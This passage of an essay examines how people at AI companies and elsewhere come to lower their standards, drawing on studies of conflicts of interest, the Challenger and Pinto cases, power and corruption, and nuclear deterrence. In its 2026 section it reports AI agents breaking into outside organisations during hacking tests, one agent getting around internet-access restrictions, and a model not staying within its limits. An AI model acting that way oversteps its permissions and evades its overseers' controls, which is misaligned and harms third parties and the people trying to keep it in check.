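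*Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021) reports an earlier experiment on how people judge someone who delegates. In 2019 the researchers had 149 participants at a German university solve logic puzzles. Each then chose whether a third person's bonus would depend on the participant's own answers or an agent's. For some participants the agent was another person, and for the rest it was an algorithm that the researchers had programmed to make as many mistakes as people did. The people whose bonuses were at stake could raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to €4, and said in advance what they would do after a success or a failure.

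Even after failures, the people who set the rewards gave small ones on average. In the group with the algorithm, participants who failed on their own got €0.85, while those who let the algorithm fail for them got €1.30. Participants who delegated to another person gained only about 10 cents by doing so, which could easily be chance. Feier and colleagues concluded that people can shift blame to a machine but not to a human agent. The evidence for that is modest, because the 44-cent difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.041) and the researchers did not directly test whether it was larger than the 10-cent gain.

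They said their result showed that people can rid themselves of guilt by delegating to machines, but they measured how others treated the participants, not how the participants felt. They also mention a 2017 experiment by Christina Strobel and Oliver Kirchkamp, in which people who shared a decision with a machine felt about as guilty as those who shared it with a person. Participants in their own study didn't seem to take advantage of the leniency either. When the agent was an algorithm, 56% delegated, compared with 46% when it was a person, a difference that could be chance. People mostly delegated when they thought they had done badly on the puzzles.

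Both experiments tested people who use AI, whereas Petra builds it, so the results don't directly show whether building it corrupts her. They are still relevant to what she builds, because she and her colleagues help decide whether customers must say exactly what they want and whether the system will refuse to do it. Köbis and colleagues found that the machine complied less often with requests to cheat when simple instructions forbade cheating at that particular task, though the instructions usually didn't stop it altogether. If Petra's company sells a system that accepts "increase profits" as a complete instruction, some customers will probably cheat without explicitly asking it to, and the company now has good reason to expect that.

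## Money, colleagues and slowly shifting standards

People make excuses for work they suspect is wrong, but a job may also be part of the reason someone never suspects anything. Pay, friends at work and the gradual loosening of rules can all change what honest people believe, even if nobody intends it.

### How taking a side changes private judgment

Auditors are supposed to judge a company's accounts impartially, but they also want the company to keep hiring them. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors at a large American firm five invented cases that the accounting rules didn't clearly settle. The half told to imagine that the company had hired them approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for the half told to imagine that they worked for an outside investor.

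The difference is modest, but these auditors had reasons to be wary of bias. Their consent forms were titled "Auditor independence and bias", and they had all recently left Arthur Andersen, a firm that shut down after a conviction (later overturned) for obstructing justice. It also made no difference whether they worked out their own answer before or after judging the company's.

The second experiment used 112 members of the public in groups of four: a buyer, a seller and an adviser to each. They all read the same file about an invented company. Each adviser then gave an estimate of the company's value that only the researchers would see, and earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of the $14 million estimated by a panel of experts. The sellers' advisers estimated $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers $9.8 million. The advisers had nothing to gain by skewing these estimates,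 so they probably believed them. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by only about $130,000.

Taking a side was enough to bias the advisers' private estimates. The researchers had expected money to make the bias worse, but it made no significant difference whether advisers got a fixed $9, got a share of the gains from the deal, or depended on their client for future business. In a third experiment, every adviser got the fixed fee, and those who chatted with their clients for a few minutes about home towns and hobbies did not differ significantly from those who never met them.

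These results don't show that money is harmless. Each pay group had only about 20 advisers, and they were playing for a few dollars, while people at AI companies may own shares worth millions. But Moore and colleagues suggest a reason why money might distort private beliefs less than loyalty does. Someone who can say "I only did it for the money" doesn't need to believe what he said for his client. The start-up worker who told Michael Nielsen about the nice house and car still put the chance of extinction at 50%, while a colleague who needed to think of the work as noble might have lowered that estimate.

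*Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for the way conflicts of interest compromise professionals without their noticing. Self-interest may affect people automatically, while remembering a professional duty takes deliberate thought. If so, telling Petra to be objective won't help much. Giving someone else the job of arguing against her might help, because taking a side would bias that person in the other direction. Taking a side would also bias people whose job is to campaign against AI companies.

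### Should a safety researcher own shares?

Carlsmith joined Anthropic to help design its model's character, and the job came with shares. When he published his reasons for joining, a reader asked why he was comfortable with the shares. The reader thought anyone doing such work should make sure they wouldn't lose a fortune by concluding that further training or release was unsafe.

Another Anthropic employee replied that he owned shares and that they hardly affected his decisions. He wasn't sure he had ever thought about them when arguing inside the company for something that would cost it money. A reader answered that this was poor evidence, because people don't notice everything that influences them. The employee accepted that he might be wrong. He said he was certainly biased by his friends, his secure and prestigious job, his wish not to hurt anyone's feelings and the appeal of being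 in the know. But he felt quite sure that the shares contributed only "a tiny tiny fraction", and he didn't expect outsiders to take his word for it.

The experiments partly support both of them. The advisers' role affected their private beliefs, while their pay had no detectable effect, which roughly matches how the employee ranked his own biases. But the advisers also underestimated their bias, so the employee's confidence is weak evidence that he is right.

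He had made a legally binding pledge to give half his shares to charity. According to a colleague, Anthropic adds three dollars for every dollar that relatively early employees pledge, up to half of their shares. If such an employee has $2 million in shares and pledges half, charities will get $1 million from him and $3 million from Anthropic. If the share price then halves, the employee loses $500,000 and the charities lose $2 million. The pledge reduces his selfish interest in the company's success but gives him a large unselfish one, and he may find it easier to rationalise a risky release if the money would buy malaria nets rather than a bigger house for himself.

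Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. Owning shares could bias his view of the facts, or give him a reason to act against an unbiased view. He weighed this against the good he could do with the money, and against freedom, security, helping his family and perhaps having children. He said plainly that some of these benefits were for himself. He decided to accept the shares for now and give them up if he later concluded that he should. The plan is reasonable, but its obvious weakness is that by the time he reconsiders he will have spent months or years expecting the money. It would be safer for him to say now what would make him give up the shares.

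Other participants argued about how the choice would look. Outsiders can more easily trust a safety researcher who has no shares, but colleagues might listen more to one who can say that stopping would cost him money too. A third thought something had gone badly wrong if anyone at such a company cared more about money than about human survival. The person who had started the argument replied that it would rarely be obvious that survival was at stake in a particular decision, and that even honourable people rationalise when the facts are unclear. That fits the experiments with auditors, who also judged cases with no clear answer.

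Carlsmith raised the possibility of paying safety staff in cash, while keeping their total pay in line with everyone else's. If they earned less, some good researchers would probably work on making models more capable instead. Cash of equal value seems better for anyone whose judgment can delay a release. They would still have a salary to protect, but they wouldn't get richer if a release raised the share price.

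### Colleagues who agree

One participant recalled an earlier argument that having friends and colleagues who all believe something probably distorts a person's judgment more than owning shares does. He thought this might be true, but took it as a reason to guard against both. Carlsmith took the danger seriously too. He had published his main views on AI before he joined, so he and others can compare his later opinions with them, and he planned to keep talking to people with different views. He wouldn't rule out moving closer to his colleagues' opinions, because they might turn out to be right.

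Agreement is good evidence when people reach it separately. If fifty of Petra's colleagues had each studied the risks alone and concluded that their company made the world safer, she would have a strong reason to think so. But if they all heard the argument from the founder, and applied for the job because they liked it, their agreement is little more evidence than the founder's opinion alone, even though it feels like more when she has lunch with them.

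People also overestimate agreement when those who disagree keep quiet. Carlsmith negotiated the terms for his writing in advance. Anthropic must approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can write freely about other subjects, including AI, as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also planned to keep the company's communications staff informed about his writing on AI. He still expected some informal pressure, and said that if he couldn't write as much or as freely as he wanted, he would have a strong reason to leave.

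When the governance researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an exit agreement that would have stopped him from voicing his concerns, as NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* recounts. He thought he would lose shares that made up most of his family's wealth. After the press reported on OpenAI's exit agreements, the company said it would not enforce them. Such agreements also affect the people who stay, because they don't hear why their colleagues left.

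### Sharma's letter

In his February 2026 resignation letter, Mrinank Sharma praised his colleagues at Anthropic for their sincerity, kindness and willingness to make difficult decisions. But he also admitted that he found it hard to let his values govern his actions, and wrote that people at the company "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". *A 'World in Peril'* (Hawley, 2026) prints the letter in full.

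Sharma speaks warmly of the people he is leaving and includes himself in the criticism, so he doesn't seem to be acting on a grudge. His two years at the company included work on defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism. He was especially proud of his recent efforts to help the company live up to its values through "internal transparency mechanisms", so he had presumably seen some need for them. But he describes no incident in the letter and doesn't say whether anyone gave in to the pressure. Nurses and teachers could report the same pressure in their work, and he wrote that society at large has this problem too. His reasons for leaving also included a wish to write and perhaps study poetry.

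When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, he wrote more bluntly that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2026). His claim is easier to check than Sharma's remark because a company's budget reflects its priorities. OpenAI had publicly promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by 2023 to the team Leike helped lead, and its records would show how much the team actually got.

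### Paying for criticism

University researchers who study the ethics of AI can disagree with a company without losing their jobs, unless the company is paying for their research. In *Your Thoughts for a Penny?*, Cath and Keyes draw on their time as PhD students in Britain and the United States to describe how companies sponsor doctorates and joint projects. They call this sponsorship a cunning investment. They argue that criticising a sponsor doesn't free a researcher from complicity and often serves the sponsor. For example, a company can point to the critics it funds when someone accuses it of avoiding scrutiny.

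Cath and Keyes recommend refusal, though they think even critical engagement with the industry involves complicity. Their stories show how uncomfortable it is to depend on a company one distrusts, but not whether sponsorship changes what researchers conclude. The advisers who earned a fixed $9 were biased even though they had nothing to gain, which suggests that funding without conditions could still affect what researchers conclude. But those advisers had agreed to advise one side, whereas a student with a scholarship hasn't agreed to help her sponsor.

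Companies have more direct power over the ethics researchers they employ. In December 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, lost her job after a dispute over a paper about the risks of large language models. She said Google had fired her, and Google said it had accepted her resignation. Universities protect their staff from losing their jobs in this way, so sponsorship there is more likely to influence which questions people ask. A sponsored researcher might publish honest, sound papers about bias in hiring software for ten years and never ask whether her sponsor should be training more powerful models at all.

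### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber seals called O-rings were supposed to close. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded that the managers involved had followed the rules, and that the trouble lay in what NASA had gradually come to regard as acceptable. She called this gradual change the normalisation of deviance. She had begun with much the same suspicion as many other people, who blamed managers for overruling their engineers to keep to a schedule.

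Each booster joint had two O-rings, the second as a backup, and the designers had assumed that hot gas would never reach either. On the second shuttle flight, in 1981, hot gas damaged one. Engineers at NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, found what looked like a local cause, and their tests suggested that a ring could lose much more material and still seal. So they recommended flying again.

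Vaughan found that engineers and officials repeated the same steps for years. When a sign of danger appeared, officials formally acknowledged that the risk was higher than they had thought. Engineers then reviewed the evidence, officials formally accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. Each safe flight became part of the evidence for the next review. Damage to the rings became more common in 1984. In 1985, gas got past the first ring and damaged the second, which should have been almost impossible by the original reasoning. By then, people who had once been surprised by any damage had come to expect some.

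The night before Challenger's last flight was exceptionally cold. Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest earlier launch, which had one of the worst leaks. But their data were patchy, because a launch in warm weather had also leaked. They had also helped approve every earlier flight. After NASA managers challenged the engineers' reasoning, Thiokol's managers talked privately and reversed the recommendation. The engineers felt that night that they had to prove the launch was unsafe, although normally they had to show that it was safe.

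None of these decisions looked reckless to the people who made them. John Dashwood's generosity shrank in a similar way, but he wanted to keep his money, while NASA's engineers had nothing to gain from a faulty seal. A group's standards can also slip while some of its members still see the danger. Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol had warned in a memo six months earlier that a failure of the joint could kill people.

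Vaughan studied a disaster, so her book can't show how often accepting an anomaly leads to one. NASA accepted many faults that never hurt anyone, and perhaps engineers in 1981 would have called that drift too. But the agency also came to accept that foam kept breaking off the shuttle's fuel tank, until a piece destroyed Columbia in 2003.

### The man who didn't recall the Pinto

Vaughan's engineers had long meetings about the O-rings, but Gioia (2013) hardly thought about the danger of Pinto fires, according to his memoir *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics*, first published in 1992. He had marched against the Vietnam War and criticized corporate ethics in business school. He astonished his friends by joining Ford in 1972, and told them he could do more to change business from the inside. He soon cut his hair, and he enjoyed the work and the pay.

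A year later he was coordinating Ford's recalls. He ran about 100 campaigns, more than half of them about safety, and decided which new reports of trouble deserved attention. The legal office had banned the word "problem" from public use, so people said "condition". At first he woke at night wondering whether he had left a stranger in danger. The worry soon faded, and he came to think he couldn't do the job well if he let himself feel much.

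A few of the reports concerned the Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could burst when another car hit it from behind. They showed no clear pattern. One came with photographs of a burned-out Pinto in which several people had died. Gioia was disturbed, but he filed it with the rest. Later he saw a burned Pinto at a company depot and was so revolted that he asked his department to consider a recall. His colleagues wondered why he had brought it up, and everyone, including Gioia, voted against it. Then the department learned of Ford's own crash tests, in which the tank had ruptured badly in 8 of 11 cars. The department compared the Pinto with rival small cars, found it "merely the worst of a bad lot", and voted against a recall again, with Gioia in the majority.

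He explains his conduct with the psychological idea of a script, a learned routine for understanding a situation and acting on it. Following his script, he looked for frequent failures or a traceable cause. The Pinto reports showed neither, so he overlooked them. The script didn't include considering whether it was right to leave people in these cars. He insists that he hadn't sold out, and mentions that he owned a Pinto at the time and sold it to his sister. A script may suit a job with hundreds of cases, but it works badly when the dangerous case looks like all the others.

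Gioia admits that his explanation may look self-serving, and he wrote it long after the events. The votes may also have been easier to defend than he came to believe. He repeats the story that Ford rejected an $11 repair after comparing its cost with the value of the lives it would save, set at $200,000 each. The legal scholar Gary Schwartz argued in 1991 that the memo behind this story was written for regulators and dealt with a different kind of accident, and that the Pinto was about as safe overall as other small cars of its time. But people were burning to death in rear-end collisions, and Gioia now thinks he should have done everything he could to get the cars off the road.

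His case comes closer to moral corruption than most of those from Los Alamos. He writes that he would have favoured a recall before he joined Ford, and that he now teaches that Ford had a duty to order one, but he felt no strong obligation while he worked there. He left in 1975, but for several years after he began teaching the case, he still believed he had voted correctly. His old standards returned much more slowly than one would expect if only the office had been influencing him. He had also joined Ford with the same plan as many safety researchers who join an AI company.

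Gioia doubts that codes of ethics or exhortations help, because nobody connects them with the file on the desk. He suggests training people with cases that interrupt their routine and prompt them to stop and think. Denise might have a rule that she must write down who would be hurt if the tests were wrong before she can approve a model. But by the thirtieth model, she may be copying her previous answer.

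### Do small dishonest acts grow?

Vaughan and Gioia describe single cases, but psychologists have tried to produce something similar in the laboratory, usually with cheating, which is easier to measure than a decline in standards. Welsh, Ordóñez and colleagues, in *The slippery slope* (2015), ran four experiments and found that people cheated more when the temptation grew gradually than when it appeared all at once. They thought that small misdeeds are easier to rationalise, and that each rationalisation makes the next one easier. In one experiment they prevented cheating by having people think about risks and bad outcomes just beforehand, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect*.

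In *The brain adapts to dishonesty*, Garrett, Lazzaro and colleagues (2016) had participants advise a partner on how much money was in a jar of pennies. When participants could profit by misleading the partner, their lies tended to get bigger over time. Brain scans showed that the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, responded less and less to these lies. The more the response fell from one lie to the next, the more the following lie tended to grow. Engelmann and Fehr (2016) noted in a commentary that the researchers had varied the payments at random, which ruled out some simpler explanations, such as the brain getting used to the rewards. In Scientific American's *Liar, Liar*, the neuroscientist Tom Johnstone called the idea intriguing but said someone needed to repeat the study with more people.

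Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of either study, and related experiments have had mixed results. In the first experiment of *Cognitive load promotes honesty* (2022), dishonesty tended to decline over time, although the trend was weak and the researchers hadn't set out to test it. They suggested that their different way of paying people might explain it. *When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) discusses people's tendency to cheat most when their chances to cheat are about to run out. This tendency, rather than habit, could explain a rise in dishonesty towards the end of an experiment.

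*The Road to Bribery and Corruption* (2017), by Nils Köbis and colleagues, most directly challenges the idea that people slide into corruption gradually. Participants played a bidding game in which they could bribe an official for an unfair advantage. Some could first offer a small bribe, such as a banquet, and later a large one, such as a holiday. Others could offer the large bribe straight away. In four experiments, severe corruption was more likely when the chance came abruptly, though the first experiment had only 86 students, according to Jacobs in *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior*. Perhaps people find it easier to justify one serious act than to bribe someone twice.

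Both patterns could occur at an AI company. A founder might decide in one evening, with no small steps beforehand, to build something that he thinks could kill everyone. His staff might then spend years getting used to less thorough tests. The experiments give some reason to think that standards drift, but they lasted about an hour and involved lies about small sums of money. Vaughan's and Gioia's accounts are therefore more relevant, even though each covers a single case.

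One well-known result in this field failed to replicate. In 2008 Nina Mazar and two colleagues reported that people who had tried to recall the Ten Commandments cheated less on a test, claiming to have solved 1.45 fewer problems than people who had recalled something neutral. Twenty-five laboratories later repeated the experiment. In the main analysis, which covered 19 of them and more than 4,600 people, those who had the moral reminder claimed 0.11 *more* problems, a difference that could easily be chance. A company shouldn't expect much from reading out its values before a release meeting. The failure is also a reason to be cautious about Welsh and colleagues' quick remedy, which nobody has tested nearly as thoroughly.

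### Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company intends to have as its models become more dangerous. It once included a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate, but Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026. Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

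The break-ins that led both companies to pause some training that summer happened during tests of their models' hacking skills. OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models broke into the systems of three organisations. Nolan reports that both companies were said to be working on more powerful models at the same time. In September OpenAI paused more training after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India. It then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within the limits it was given in internal tests.

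The pledge is the best evidence for people who think that standards are eroding. Anthropic made it when it had little to lose from a pause, and dropped it when it might have had a great deal to lose. The new condition may almost never require a pause, because frontier companies are rarely far ahead of one another. The summer's events also look rather like the sequence Vaughan described. A sign of danger appeared, the companies acknowledged and reviewed it, and OpenAI began training a stronger model on 28 August. Like NASA's engineers, executives have technical reasons for reassurance. According to Nolan, they say that more powerful models usually follow users' intentions better, though the consequences can be worse when they don't.

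Others would say that Anthropic is revising its standards and OpenAI is enforcing its own. Anthropic changed its rule in public, where anyone could object, while NASA's engineers lowered their standard without announcing it or thinking they were doing so. If Amodei is right that a careful company at the front makes everyone safer, promising to stop alone was a mistake, and Anthropic was right to correct it. Both AI companies also stopped some of their work, whereas NASA never grounded the shuttle over the O-rings before Challenger. OpenAI gave up a major release while preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could exceed $1 trillion.

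The September pause is awkward for the theory of drift. When people get used to incidents, they should respond less to each one, but OpenAI seems to have responded to a fairly small breach with a broader pause than before. (The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites in the summer, so the comparison isn't clean.)

Whether or not the change was wise, Anthropic's new policy is looser than the old one because it permits development the old one would have stopped. OpenAI's decision to shelve Astra looks like real enforcement. But we can learn little from either about the kind of drift Vaughan described, which happened in routine reviews that the public never saw. A company might respond well to a publicized break-in and still get used to small failures in testing.

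The companies have records that would help settle the matter. One could check whether OpenAI wrote down its conditions for restarting training before it saw the results of its investigation, and whether it met them. One could also count how often a company responded to a failed safety test by changing the model, and how often by changing the test. A few changes to the tests would be normal. But if nearly all the changes made the tests easier to pass, they would be hard to explain as learning, even if each came with a good argument.

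Comparing decisions over time matters because a company's standards can slip even when no employee's do. Suppose everyone who remembers the pledge eventually leaves, as Sharma and Coxon did for their own reasons, and the newcomers learn the present rules as normal. Interviewers would find no one whose standards had slipped. A better test would be to remove the dates and model names from old incident reports, mix them with recent ones, and ask the current staff what they would do about each. If they would allow a release despite a failure that stopped one two years earlier, they should be able to say what evidence has since made that failure less worrying. Outside evaluators could run this test on a company, and Denise could ask a colleague to try it on her by adding a file she rejected in her first year to the pile on her desk.

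## Power over dangerous systems: executives and officials

A company's standards can slip gradually without anyone deciding to lower them, but a chief executive or a president can also lower them with a single decision. So it matters how power affects the few people who have it. The historian Lord Acton wrote that power tends to corrupt. A rival saying, often credited to Abraham Lincoln, is that "if you want to test a man's character, give him power", which implies that power only reveals what was already there. If that is right, the public could be fairly safe by choosing its leaders well, but if Acton is right, good leaders could still become corrupt once they have power.

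### What people do when they get power

In 1972 the psychologist David Kipnis had 28 business students supervise workers on a simulated job. He told half of the students that they could transfer workers or change their pay. *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013) reports that the students with these powers made 198 attempts to influence their workers and relied on persuasion in only 32 of them (16%). They also rated their workers lower than the other students did, and 35% said they would like to meet a worker for a coffee or a coke, compared with 79% of the students without these powers.

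The managers without powers used only persuasion because they had no other option, and giving someone a pay rise isn't corrupt. The low ratings and the coffee result are more interesting, because they suggest that people with power over others come to think less of them. But the sample was small, with 14 managers in each group, and the coffee result comes to 5 people against 11. MacLellan could find no published replication, even after asking several experts, so he ran a small pilot for his undergraduate thesis. His student managers used power in one of 16 attempts when they had it and one of 12 when they didn't, which is too little data to refute Kipnis.

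In 2015 Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, reported two better experiments, with real money. In the first, they made 162 of 478 students at a Swiss university leaders at random. Each leader could keep a default split of the money, give up a little to help the followers, or take 50 extra points at a cost to the followers of 60 in total. Some leaders had one follower and others had three. Some also had a fourth option, which was to take 150 points at a cost of 180. The estimated chance that a leader took one of the selfish options was:

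| | One follower | Three followers |
|---|---|---|
| Three options | 39% | 61% |
| Four options | 59% | 78% |

Bendahan and colleagues concluded that power corrupts, counting both extra followers and extra options as power. But their design also changed the harm to each follower and the size of the reward. With three followers, a loss of 60 points came to only 20 each, so a leader could take the money without hurting anyone very much, as in Glover's example of the bandits and the beans. The fourth option also tripled the reward, and a leader who turns down 50 points and accepts 150 may have been willing to accept 150 with less power too.

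In the second experiment, the researchers first asked everyone what a responsible leader should do, and only 3% chose the selfish option. Then 168 of the students made 15 decisions each as leaders. A random 72 of them got two more followers after the fifth decision and the fourth option after the tenth. Among the leaders who hadn't endorsed the selfish option beforehand, 47% of those whose power stayed the same avoided it throughout the last ten decisions, compared with 19% of those who gained power. People who scored high on honesty in a personality test behaved better at the start, but the researchers found no sign that honesty protected them as their power grew. The effect of power was larger in people with more testosterone. Extra followers alone made a small difference that could be chance (p = 0.06), and most of the change came with the fourth option, so temptation probably explains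 much of the effect.

*Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012), by Katherine DeCelles and colleagues, is closer to the saying about Lincoln. The researchers measured moral identity, which is how much traits such as being fair and caring matter to a person's sense of who they are. In one experiment, described in Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Power Corrupts*, 102 undergraduates wrote about either a time they felt powerful or an ordinary day. Each then took up to ten points from a shared pool. Taking more points improved a student's chance of winning $100 in a lottery, but the lottery would be cancelled if people took too many. Students who wrote about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points whatever their moral identity. Among those who wrote about power, students with a weak moral identity took 7.5 and those with a strong one took 5.5. In a survey of 173 working adults, assertive people were more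 likely than passive ones to say they had cheated their employer that week if they had a weak moral identity, and less likely if they had a strong one.

These undergraduates had no power, though, and had only remembered having some. The survey relied on people to admit wrongdoing, and someone who describes himself as very caring may also be keen to look caring. In *Interpersonal Power*, a review of the research, Sturm and Antonakis (2014) say that power usually brings a sense of entitlement but that its consequences are not always predictably negative, which seems about right. Power may well bring out differences between people while also making most of them somewhat worse.

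### How much a laboratory can show

These experiments were all short, and the leaders then went back to being students. Even if Bendahan and colleagues are right, they found people abusing power, not the lasting change that moral corruption involves. Their leaders also got the job by lottery, whereas people who run AI companies wanted the job and worked hard for it. The public therefore has to worry about who seeks power as well as what power does to them.

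It is hard to tell whether the small stakes in the second experiment lead us to underestimate or overestimate how easily powerful people are tempted. The leaders took home between $35 and $98. If a bigger prize tempted people who had resisted a small one, a fortune in shares would presumably tempt more of them. But the leaders were anonymous and had nothing to lose. A chief executive has a reputation, can end up in court, and would die with everyone else if his company caused human extinction. Denise gets no bonus for a bad decision and could gain at most a quiet month from it.

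The result about broken standards probably carries over best. Nearly all the leaders had said what a responsible leader would do, and about four in five of those who gained power then did something worse at least once. Most of them were presumably sincere when they said it. So if a founder promised to use his billions for humanity's benefit before he had them, that promise is weak evidence of what he will do now. The AI case also resembles the laboratory because a release that adds slightly to everyone's risk spreads the loss over eight billion people, while the gain goes to a few.

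### When a good person has reason to become worse

In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), the philosopher Gregory Kavka describes a situation in which a good person ought to make himself worse on purpose, whereas Acton treated it as obviously bad if power makes people worse. Kavka imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to strike back. It can't bluff, because spies or leaks would give it away. But if the attack came anyway, striking back would kill many millions of innocent people and might add enough fallout to end the human race, and the nation knows that nothing it could still achieve would justify that.

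Kavka calls this a special deterrent situation. A person is in one if he reasonably and correctly believes that (1) he probably has to form a real intention to harm innocent people to prevent a terrible and unjust attack, (2) this intention will very likely prevent the attack, (3) the harm he threatens is about as large as the harm of the attack, or smaller, and (4) he would have conclusive moral reasons not to carry out the threat. In his later book, *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, Kavka rewrote the third condition to say that a utilitarian calculation must substantially favour having the intention.

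Suppose, using invented figures, that without a threat of retaliation there is a 20% chance of an attack that kills 100 million people. A sincere threat cuts the chance to 1%, but carrying it out would kill another 100 million. Expected deaths still fall from 20 million to 2 million. Kavka concludes that it is right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out.

That contradicts the principle, which most people accept, that it is wrong to intend to do what one knows is wrong. A man loading his gun to murder his neighbour is no better if the neighbour dies first. But Kavka points out that an intention to retaliate is unusual, because it does good by affecting what other people do, and if it works, it never has to be carried out.

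A second paradox is that a good and rational person can't form the intention to retaliate, though a vengeful person could do so without difficulty. The good and rational person knows he would have conclusive reasons not to retaliate. If he doesn't accept them as conclusive, he isn't good, and if he accepts them and is still disposed to retaliate, he isn't rational. He can promise himself that he will retaliate, but that is only trying to form the intention.

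A good person may have a duty to corrupt himself. He could try to re-educate himself, much as a lazy student might enrol at a good college hoping to pick up his classmates' habits. Or he could hand the decision to someone vengeful, or to a machine that retaliates automatically. If he is already rather vengeful, it might even be wrong for him to reform. Kavka admits that we don't know what to think of such people. We most admire someone who sincerely tries to corrupt himself and fails, since a person who refuses seems too fond of his own purity and one who succeeds can't have been very good to begin with.

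Kavka's argument doesn't cover a founder who says he had to become ruthless to keep up with his rivals, though the argument might appeal to him. Kavka's leader does good by being frightening, before he has harmed anyone. The founder prevents nothing by becoming someone who no longer minds ruthless acts. He is really saying that the acts are useful, so he has to defend them, as Walzer's politician does.

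### Gauthier, Lewis and McMahan

David Gauthier thought that a good person could avoid Kavka's second and third paradoxes. In a 1984 paper he argued that if it is rational to form the intention to retaliate, it is also rational to carry it out. A rational leader could then make the threat without first corrupting himself. Dworkin's *Nuclear Intentions* (1985) argued similarly that if a threat is morally legitimate, carrying it out needs no separate justification. This is hard to accept when the threat has failed and a president is about to kill millions of people for a policy that can no longer protect anyone. By *Assure and Threaten* (1994), Gauthier no longer defended carrying out a threat that had failed, though he still thought it could be rational to keep a promise to one's own disadvantage.

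David Lewis replied to Gauthier in *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984). He sided with Kavka, because intending to retaliate and retaliating are different acts, and one can be right and the other wrong. In his view, officers who protected their country by sincerely intending to commit a pointless massacre would be both its benefactors and "evil beyond imagining". He saw no need for a single verdict on them, which he thought only a last judgment would require.

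But Lewis also thought that the puzzle had nothing to do with real nuclear weapons. After a large attack, a president would know roughly where some bombs had fallen and little else. He couldn't know whether he still had a country to protect, or whether a counterattack might destroy the enemy's remaining missiles or stop the war. He could therefore intend to do whatever turned out to be right, without ever intending a useless massacre, and with an arsenal like America's, that would be enough to deter the enemy. Lewis wanted anyone in charge who did intend pointless slaughter removed at once.

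His argument depends on deterrence being easy, which is more plausible for a superpower than for a country with six missiles. But his general point that carrying out a threat usually has some use applies widely. Suppose Denise threatens to withdraw a model that hospitals rely on unless the company hands over its logs. The company refuses, and withdrawing the model would now hurt patients. That looks like Kavka's situation, except that other companies are watching and will all stop sending her logs if she gives in, so she may have a good reason to carry out the threat.

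A more direct objection to Kavka is that intending to massacre people is wrong however well it works. Kroon (1996), in *Deterrence and the Fragility of Rationality*, calls an argument of this sort the most famous philosophical criticism of nuclear deterrence. Jeff McMahan examined it in "Deterrence and Deontology" (1985). If the rule against wrongful intentions is absolute, it forbids the intention no matter how many people would die without it, which is very hard to believe. If it isn't absolute, one has to weigh the wrong of the intention against the disaster it prevents. That seems right, and it leaves Kavka's first paradox mostly intact. A leader who makes such a threat still bears some blame for it and ought to look for a way to stop making it.

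### The codes beside the volunteer's heart

Kavka's leader needs to be able to kill millions. Roger Fisher, who taught law at Harvard, worried that presidents would find it too easy. An officer with the nuclear codes follows the president everywhere. In 1981, Fisher suggested in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the codes should instead go in a capsule implanted next to a volunteer's heart. The volunteer would carry a butcher's knife, and the president would have to kill him with it before launching the missiles. Fisher's friends in the Pentagon were appalled, and told him that this would distort the president's judgment and he might never push the button.

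Milgram's experiments support Fisher's view that distance matters. A president who would order millions of deaths but can't bring himself to cause one is reacting to distance, not to the reasons for the strike. But Fisher's friends also had reason to object. Having to use the knife doesn't help the president judge whether a strike is justified. It makes him more reluctant in every case, and an enemy who knows about it has less to fear. In the long run, it might also favour presidents who could kill the volunteer calmly, and they are the people least fit to have the codes.

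An AI company has no obvious equivalent of the volunteer. Before approving a release, an executive could meet someone an earlier model harmed, which might well do him good. But he can't meet the victims of the catastrophe he is risking, because it hasn't happened yet.

### Threatening to sabotage a rival's AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, applied deterrence to AI. They argued that a state would hold back from trying to dominate the world through AI because it would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Rivals might start with spying and covert cyberattacks on the training, and go as far as bombing data centres. The three named this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and thought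 the great powers were already more or less in it.

Threatening sabotage seems to avoid Kavka's problem. Sabotage can stop a training run before the system exists, whereas retaliation can't undo a nuclear attack. If the run is as dangerous as the saboteur thinks, he has a strong reason to carry out his threat and may not need to kill anyone. His situation doesn't meet Kavka's fourth condition, so a decent president could sincerely intend to carry out the sabotage and stay decent.

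The problem may return at the highest level of escalation. Suppose a rival with nuclear weapons puts its data centre under a mountain, where only a large missile strike would reach it. If the strike had a good chance of starting a nuclear war, launching it might be wrong even though only the threat of it had held the rival back. Kavka made a similar point to Lewis about nuclear escalation, that milder threats may work only because a much worse one is behind them.

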